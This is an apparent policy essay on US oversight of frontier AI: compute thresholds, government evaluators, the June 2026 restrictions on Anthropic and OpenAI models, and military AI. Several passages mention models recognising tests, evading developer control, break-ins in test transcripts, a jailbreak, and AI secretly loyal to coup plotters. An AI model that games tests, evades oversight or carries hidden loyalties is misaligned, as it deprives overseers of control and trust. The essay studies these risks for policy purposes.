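A regulator also has to decide which models to test. The usual threshold of 10^26 operations misses some very capable models that took less computation to train. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

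6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and programming tests in January 2025.

The threshold also weakens as engineers improve their methods. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many and have no obligations to the regulator. Training models on the answers of larger ones weakens the threshold further.

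Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones, and CAISI has too few people to test them all. It would be better to keep the threshold as a first filter and let officials add any model that does well on a short test of dangerous abilities. Developers would be less certain which rules apply to them, so the test should be public where that wouldn't help attackers.

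### Finding enough good evaluators

Government evaluators working inside companies would help with several of these problems. They could use the developer's own tools to draw out a model's abilities, and spend months testing instead of 30 days. They could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, which testers who see only its answers can't do.

Placing government evaluators at AI companies needn't cost much. METR placed six people at Anthropic. If the government did the same at all six companies that signed the accord, it would need 36 evaluators, who would cost about $12.6 million a year at IFP's rate. That is more than CAISI's entire current budget from Congress, but only 15 per cent of what IFP thinks CAISI needs. Finding 36 people good enough to challenge the companies' researchers would be harder than paying them.

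Special hiring rules would make that easier. IFP suggests using federal posts for senior scientists, but pay for those posts was generally capped at $225,700 in 2025, only about $30,000 above the ordinary limit. Congress could go further and let CAISI set its own salaries, as it already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators do. It could also establish CAISI in law. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to do that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this would protect CAISI from political pressure and help it attract talent. Researchers have little reason to leave secure jobs for an agency that a new administration could close. But a statute wouldn't stop the White House from choosing a compliant director.

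Private evaluators could add capacity later, but there are few beyond some small non-profits such as METR, and standards are uneven. Anthropic traced all four of the break-ins it found in its test transcripts to tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The government can accredit firms like this, but accreditation won't give them skills they lack, and CAISI would need its own experts to judge which firms qualify. It therefore seems safer to start with government evaluators and approve private ones later, as ARI proposes, than to require private audits immediately.

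Only the government can check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb is right, because the correct answer is secret. The Energy Department and its national laboratories have the knowledge to do this, and CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Other agencies could contribute expertise to similar work on biological and chemical weapons. The public would have to trust the detailed results without seeing them, but officials could publish which models they had tested and whether they had asked for changes. The laboratories would be much less help in judging whether a model could evade its developer's control, because the government has no secret knowledge about that and most of the people who study it work for AI companies.

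## Whether the power to block AI models would be abused

Even an agency with excellent testers could block a model for a bad reason. An official who can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company that has criticised the president, help one of its rivals, or keep the strongest systems for the government. Libertarians, civil-liberties groups and some AI safety researchers who otherwise want strict rules share this worry. In June 2026 the Trump administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which provides a real case for judging whether the worry is justified.

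### How the administration restricted the models

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 itself went only to selected organisations. The next day, Amodei published the essay asking for a government power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government in effect blocked both of his company's models.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the decision to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

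A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could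 reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

No legal order required OpenAI to delay the wider launch of GPT‑5.6 Sol. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was giving the model only to a small group of partners and had told officials which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, the White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

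| Model | Form of restriction | Began | Eased | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export-licence requirement | 12 June | — | 30 June | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Export-licence requirement | 12 June | 26 June, for selected US institutions | 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to the developer | 26 June | — | 9 July | 13 days |

### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's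 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never on anything like this scale.

Export law is poorly suited to these models. Fable runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and people use it over the internet, so the model's weights never leave the company. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised businesses that using software remotely in this way isn't an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. The letter also applied a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreigner, so a Canadian using Fable to draft contracts needed a licence.

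Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the authority is plausible because export rules also cover information needed to develop or use hacking tools, which a model might produce. Even on this theory, the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

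No court decided whether the Commerce Secretary's letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore send the same letter to another developer while the legal question remains open.

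### Whether officials had a good reason

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic had said for months that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. If a simple trick got past Fable's safeguards, the public now had a dangerous hacking tool by Anthropic's own account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes administration officials telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

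Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. Anthropic had given access to Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

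Anthropic disputed most of the government's account of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

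Lutnick's letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence and didn't mention the jailbreak, as Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

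The jailbreak was probably minor, given how many outside experts sided with Anthropic. But officials who had known about it for a day couldn't be sure of that, and a pause of a few days would have been defensible. An 18-day pause is harder to defend, because the government hasn't published evidence to justify it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline, and should get some deference in an emergency, but that there was no real jailbreak in this case.

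There is some evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic. They had been fighting the company for months over its Pentagon contract, and Hegseth celebrated the export controls in public. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In September, Lutnick explained in an interview with Axios why he trusted Anthropic again: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). But the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, though it had no such quarrel with that company, so it probably restricted Anthropic partly out of fear of hacking.

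The evidence that officials were helping a rival is weaker. President Trump told Axios (2026) that "a competitor and a part owner", meaning Amazon, had turned Anthropic in. Amazon makes its own models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

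Some safety researchers worry about a coup, which would be much worse than an unfair delay. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a few people could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They reason that a dictator today depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, any of whom might refuse an illegal order, and that AI able to do their work would remove that check.

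The report, from the research group Forethought, lists three ways this could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could get exclusive access to systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The report is about AI more capable than anything the administration restricted in June, and it warns of a danger without presenting evidence of a plot.

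A power to block AI models could increase the risk that the government has exclusive access to some of them. For example, officials might keep a model from the public because it is too good at hacking, but let the security agencies use it. The public would be safer from criminals, but the government would gain a tool that courts, journalists and opposition parties couldn't examine or match. Something like this happened on a small scale between 26 and 30 June, when selected agencies and companies could use Mythos 5 and the public couldn't use even Fable.

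The same research is also an argument against leaving companies alone. The most likely plotters on its list are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A company that nobody can inspect could keep its best model for itself or train secret loyalties into one it sells to the army. Davidson and colleagues therefore want more government oversight of frontier developers and audits for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and developers to share their strongest systems with several groups.

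A blocking law could follow this advice by making officials justify their own use of any model they keep from the public. It could also guarantee access for evaluators who answer to Congress. Neither rule would stop a president determined to break the law, but both would make it harder to gain a decisive advantage in secret.

### Two lessons from the same episode

Critics of state power see the June restrictions as proof that the government can't be trusted with the power to block models. The EFF, a group that defends civil liberties online, calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse". It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, and it thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. But it accepts that the cyber risks are real and may ultimately justify limited regulation.

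Advocates of legislation reply that the government already has the power to block AI models, so Congress should write rules for it. The libertarian Cato Institute also concludes that Congress should pass a framework for AI. It argues that the government should publish its rules, apply them only to later conduct, stay within its legal authority and treat similar companies alike, and it finds that the June decision met none of these standards.

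Opposing a new law protects developers only if the government can't block models without one, which is hard to believe after June. To be consistent, opponents would have to ask Congress to take existing powers away, perhaps by declaring that using a model over the internet isn't an export. They would also have to assume that no model will be dangerous enough to need stopping, or that developers will always voluntarily withdraw one that is.

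Legislation helps only if the new rules replace the informal power. An administration that has stretched export law once might do so again whenever it found the new statute inconvenient. The July FRONTIER Act wouldn't fully prevent this, because its limit on other restrictions applies only to imminent catastrophic risks, and Lutnick's letter cited a different risk.

GPT-5.6 is the harder case for both sides because OpenAI gave way to a request, having just watched Anthropic lose access to its best models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, and Trump has declined to rule out using the Defense Production Act. As long as officials can make such threats, a request can work like an order. Congress could at least require officials to put every request to delay a model in writing and send it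 to the relevant committees.

The episode is a stronger argument for a law than for inaction, but a law that added a new blocking power without changing the old ones would make abuse easier.

### Safeguards against abuse

**Published criteria** would tell developers in advance which findings can lead to a restriction. Their effect would depend on the wording. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of abilities, and that every model on the market is vulnerable to narrower ones. A rule against universal jailbreaks would probably have left Fable online, while a rule against any jailbreak would have removed every frontier model. Officials could publish such a rule and still keep the details of some tests secret.

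**Written reasons** would commit officials to a justification for blocking a model. Under a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. In June, Anthropic received a letter about foreign spies but only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A law could require officials to give their full reasons to the developer's security-cleared staff immediately and publish a summary within a few days.

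**Time limits** would force officials to re-examine the evidence. Lutnick's order had no end date, and after the partial release he wrote that its remaining terms would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days. A similar limit would have ended the restriction on Fable on 26 June unless the government had produced something new.

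**Appeal to a court** is the most important protection, but an ordinary lawsuit is too slow. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in March and waited until late August for its first final ruling. Challenging the export order would have been harder, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law on court review of agencies. Companies may also be afraid to sue officials whose approval they will need for the next model. A better rule would require the government to take each emergency order to a judge within about ten days, whether or not the developer objects.

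A Senate-confirmed head would have to answer senators' questions before taking the job, but this is a limited safeguard, since the Senate confirmed both Lutnick and Kessler. A fixed term and protection from dismissal would do more to make the official independent, although the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to grant such protection.

**An inspector general** could read the emails and interview the people involved to find out whether officials had acted on the evidence or on a grudge. The investigation could also check whether Jassy's call came before the letter, which Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny. But a report months later wouldn't restore lost sales, and Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

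Whistleblower protection matters because technical staff are likely to notice abuse first. If a political appointee rewrites an evaluator's finding that a model is no more dangerous than its rivals, the evaluator should be able to tell the inspector general or Congress without losing their job or security clearance. The law would need to provide a secure channel for classified evidence.

**Separation from procurement** would keep officials who buy AI from deciding which models to block. Otherwise a negotiator could delay a company's release until it lowered its price or dropped its limits on military use. Emil Michael's two roles, at the Pentagon and on the Super Intelligence Force, already create that risk. The NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon, could keep testing models while a civilian agency made the decisions.

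### Capture by industry

A regulator can also fail by being too friendly to the companies it supervises. Industry had considerable influence over the June executive order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some industry officials had pushed to cut the draft's 90 days of government access to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order set the limit at 30 days, which may be sensible, but the public had no part in choosing it.

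Anthropic fared badly in the June episode, which complicates Sacks's charge that the company wants regulation for its own advantage. Still, a law written with Anthropic's help might treat the company better than Lutnick did.

Companies could also use a blocking power against each other. Amazon may have been sincerely worried about Fable, but the next company to report a rival's jailbreak might mostly want to delay a competing product. Officials should have to disclose when a complaint comes from a competitor and reproduce the result themselves before acting.

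Protecting companies from abuse can make regulatory capture more likely. Short deadlines and easy appeals help an innocent developer, but they also help a rich one that wants to exhaust a small agency. Requiring officials to explain inaction as well as action could guard against both abuse and capture. If government testers found that a model met the published criteria for a restriction, the agency would have to issue an order or explain within a few days why it hadn't. An inspector general could then compare how the agency had treated different companies.

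### Congress as overseer

Congress questioned the June restrictions but got few answers while they were in force. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Kessler testified in July, after the controls had ended. At that hearing Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

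The Center for American Progress wants hearings on both restrictions, and possibly a way for Congress to override a president who blocks a model. An override would be difficult to use, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both attempts. Having long restrictions expire unless Congress votes to extend them would be more effective, because the president would then need Congress's support.

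The centre has also proposed a joint select committee on AI, mainly to deal with automated AI research. A joint committee has members from both chambers, so it could bring together work now spread across committees on commerce, the armed forces, intelligence and foreign affairs. Congress created a similar body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1946. That committee could write legislation, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". But it became a strong promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A permanent AI committee could become loyal to the AI industry in the same way.

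Baird prefers a commission that includes outsiders. Its members would be the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. It would study the government's role, the duties of companies, how developers, agencies and allies should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. She points to a task force set up after the attacks of September 2001 by the Markle Foundation, which she then ran. Within six months, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence, long before the official 9/11 Commission finished.

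A new panel could easily become an excuse for delay. A commission created in January 2027 would produce its first report in July, and Congress would still have to write a bill. Baird partly answers this by asking Congress to impose some requirements immediately. Giving developers seats on the panel is also risky, because they would be helping to design their own regulator. They could testify without being members.

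Some Republicans are likely to object to the purpose of a panel as well. Senator Ted Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which already handles much of this subject and would have to share it. In 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. People who want Congress to remove obstacles to AI will see little use in a panel whose main job is to design new rules. But the June restrictions were also an obstacle, and a committee with the power to subpoena documents could investigate them without recommending new regulation of AI companies.

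## Whether military AI can be overseen without losing secrecy or speed

The bills on frontier models deal with the companies that build them, so Congress would learn little from these bills about how the armed forces use AI. Older checks inside the Pentagon and Congress cover military use. Most of these checks already happen in secret, either before a weapon is used in war or afterward, so the Pentagon's objections about secrecy and speed apply to fewer of them than it might seem. A bigger problem with these checks is that the Pentagon wrote many of the rules itself and has been cutting the offices that apply them.

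### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target or the particular group of targets. A drone that attacks a tank its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous.

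Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, and for how long, to release a weapon that finds its own targets. Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it bans certain ones.

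Senior officials carry out that review twice. Before formal development, the weapon must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering. They check that the weapon will attack only within the area and time the commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request instructions. They also check the testing, the controls for switching it off and the legal review. All of them answer to the defence secretary, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the Pentagon's strongest advocates of speed.

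Many weapons don't require review by these officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and most supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, and it doesn't cover cyber weapons. The exemption for defensive systems is understandable, but these systems can still kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two allied aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software.

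The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Pentagon, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

The most important gap may be in software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, although the software directing those weapons increasingly determines what to attack and when. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets on its own. That change still wouldn't cover a program that recommends targets for a person to approve. The directive treats such a program as semi-autonomous at most, however rarely the person rejects its recommendations.

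### Lawyers, testers and inspectors general

Pentagon lawyers review each new weapon before the military buys it. They ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether any treaty forbids it. The review screens out weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as poison gas, but a lawful weapon can still hit the wrong building. Other military lawyers advise commanders on particular strikes. Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

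The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that the people selling and managing a weapon wouldn't be the only ones to judge it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

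The cuts come when the office has more work. Under the 2023 directive, it sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data on them in service. An artillery shell behaves the same way for decades, but a software update can change overnight how every drone in a fleet recognises a target, so testers need to keep retesting the drones.

Inspectors general investigate after something has gone wrong, and secrecy doesn't usually stop them because they can read classified files. But the defence secretary can legally halt an investigation to protect operational plans or intelligence, provided he explains the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general that included the Pentagon's, Robert Storch.

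### The June 2026 memorandum

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which set policy for AI in defence and intelligence. An accompanying framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, including removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and required them to assess the risks of other high-impact uses before going ahead.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable and forbids agencies to use it for unlawful surveillance, but contains no comparable public list of banned uses. The administration was due to issue a classified annex, which may contain more detailed limits. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,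 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and ordered annual reviews after that, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. Annual reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules. The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command but doesn't specify whether human control should become stricter.

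It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence another month to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. This useful step shows that the administration doesn't regard all testing as needless bureaucracy. But the methods go to White House officials for approval, so Congress would have to ask for them separately.

### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on those weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. That act also declares a national policy that AI shouldn't weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders,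 though a policy statement is weaker than a ban.

The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive. It also requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI models perform, and sets similar standards for testing publicly available models such as ChatGPT. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) calls the act's guardrails "very limited". None of these provisions specifies which Pentagon uses of AI are unacceptable.

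The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its June 2026 draft of the defence act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon. Each system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near-misses.

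The draft would also bar AI outright from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The nuclear ban follows a bipartisan proposal from 2023, but it doesn't cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning in a separate bill. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also had bills on military AI, and the Democrats' alternatives were more specific about domestic surveillance than the committee's draft.

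A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to avoid than a directive, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. Under the draft, a future secretary couldn't abolish the review. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a secretary could still decide that very little judgment is appropriate. Small Wars Journal therefore goes too far in suggesting that the draft would in effect override the June memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

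The rules had more support than the committee's 18–9 vote suggests. Republicans accepted them into the main text, and Kelly and Slotkin voted against the whole bill for other reasons. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) objected to the $1.15 trillion budget and said the bill did not address the war in Iran, but listed the AI guardrails among the senator's achievements. The House committee's version was weaker, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update to existing policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

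Negotiators could change all of this until the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on the testing office's deputy directors, its annual reports and regional test centres. Better test centres would help, but the Pentagon will also need enough independent staff to use them.

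Congress is also considering who should run the growing drone force. The Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with some authority over testing, a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026). Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are hurrying to work out the details. The command's officers will know what soldiers need, but they will also be under pressure to get drones into service, so they shouldn't be the only people who decide whether the drones are ready.

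### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what these checks can miss. Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, combines information from satellites, drones and other sources to help staff find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

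Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because a program can work as designed and still recommend the wrong target if its information is old. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

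By 26 November the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven suggested the school, how old the information was, or who received the warnings. These details matter because each possible cause needs a different remedy. A new model won't help, for example, if an analyst failed to update a database or an officer ignored a warning.

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 would probably have made no difference, because Maven didn't count as an autonomous weapon if a person approved each target. Testing Claude before its public release wouldn't have revealed an error in a military database either. The FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills would therefore have done little to prevent this strike, even if all three had been law.

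Operational testing had a better chance of catching the error. Testers could have given Maven an old map showing a barracks that had since become a school, and checked whether the system warned its users. They could also have checked whether staff at the end of a long shift noticed the mistake. If press reports about the outdated intelligence are right, a simple rule requiring recent images of every building on the target list might have been even more effective. But neither would have helped if commanders were determined to ignore the results.

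The strike is also a reason to doubt that human approval is enough. A person who sees the same outdated file as the computer will probably make the same mistake, especially if the computer has been right the last 200 times. An independent check would require someone else with a different source of information and enough time to look at it.

The pace of the attack didn't make it impossible for a second person to check each target. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one day by each working an eight-hour shift. Planners had probably chosen many of the buildings before the war began, so there may have been much more time to check them. Such checks would need trained staff, but news organisations reported in March 2025 that Hegseth planned to close the Pentagon offices that worked on reducing civilian harm.

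The Senate draft's requirement to keep targeting records would mainly have helped afterwards, by letting an inspector general reconstruct what Maven recommended and what its users saw. The repository could then have warned other units about the problem without publishing any target's location. The law would also need a deadline for a public summary, because investigators can finish their work without giving the victims' families an explanation.

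### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that the United States is putting technology that people struggle to understand inside agencies that the public can't observe. Secrecy keeps most people from learning that an AI system exists. Even an official with permission to examine it may not be able to tell why it made a particular recommendation.

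Secrecy and hard-to-explain AI decisions are each easier to deal with alone. If a bank's AI model refuses a loan for no clear reason, the customer knows and can complain. If a spy agency makes a secret decision without AI, a senator with a clearance can ask the analyst to explain it. When an AI model helps a spy agency choose someone to watch, that person won't know to complain, and the analyst may not be able to explain the choice.

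One remedy Deeks suggested in Lawfare in 2023 is a law that would regulate the riskiest national-security uses of AI much like covert actions, which are secret operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve each covert action in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. Under a similar law for AI, the president would, for example, have to take responsibility for a system that selects people for lethal attack, and a few members of Congress would know about it early enough to object.

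This would work best for whole programmes, because a president could approve using an AI targeting system in a particular war but couldn't sign a form for each of 1,000 strikes. Congress would also need to define high-risk AI clearly. Otherwise an agency could avoid the rule by describing its system as an aid to human analysts, as could easily happen with Maven.

Deeks also sees technology companies and foreign allies as possible checks, because they sometimes know about secret programmes and can refuse to help. An ally might decline to share intelligence with an AI system it considered unreliable. Anthropic tried to act as such a check, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts, with limited exceptions, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.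 These instructions protect soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its support during a battle, but they leave more of the oversight to Congress, inspectors general and the courts.

### Precedents for oversight in secret

Congress already examines some of the country's most sensitive secrets. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations into illegal spying and assassination plots. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". Members can question officials behind closed doors and restrict the agencies' funding, so secrecy doesn't make oversight of AI impossible.

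The committees still depend heavily on what agencies tell them. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its staff had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators examining its interrogation programme. AI makes oversight harder, because a senator may not know what to ask about a model's errors and often can't take a classified file to an outside expert. The committees could hire their own engineers with clearances and give them the right to run tests instead of watching an agency demonstration.

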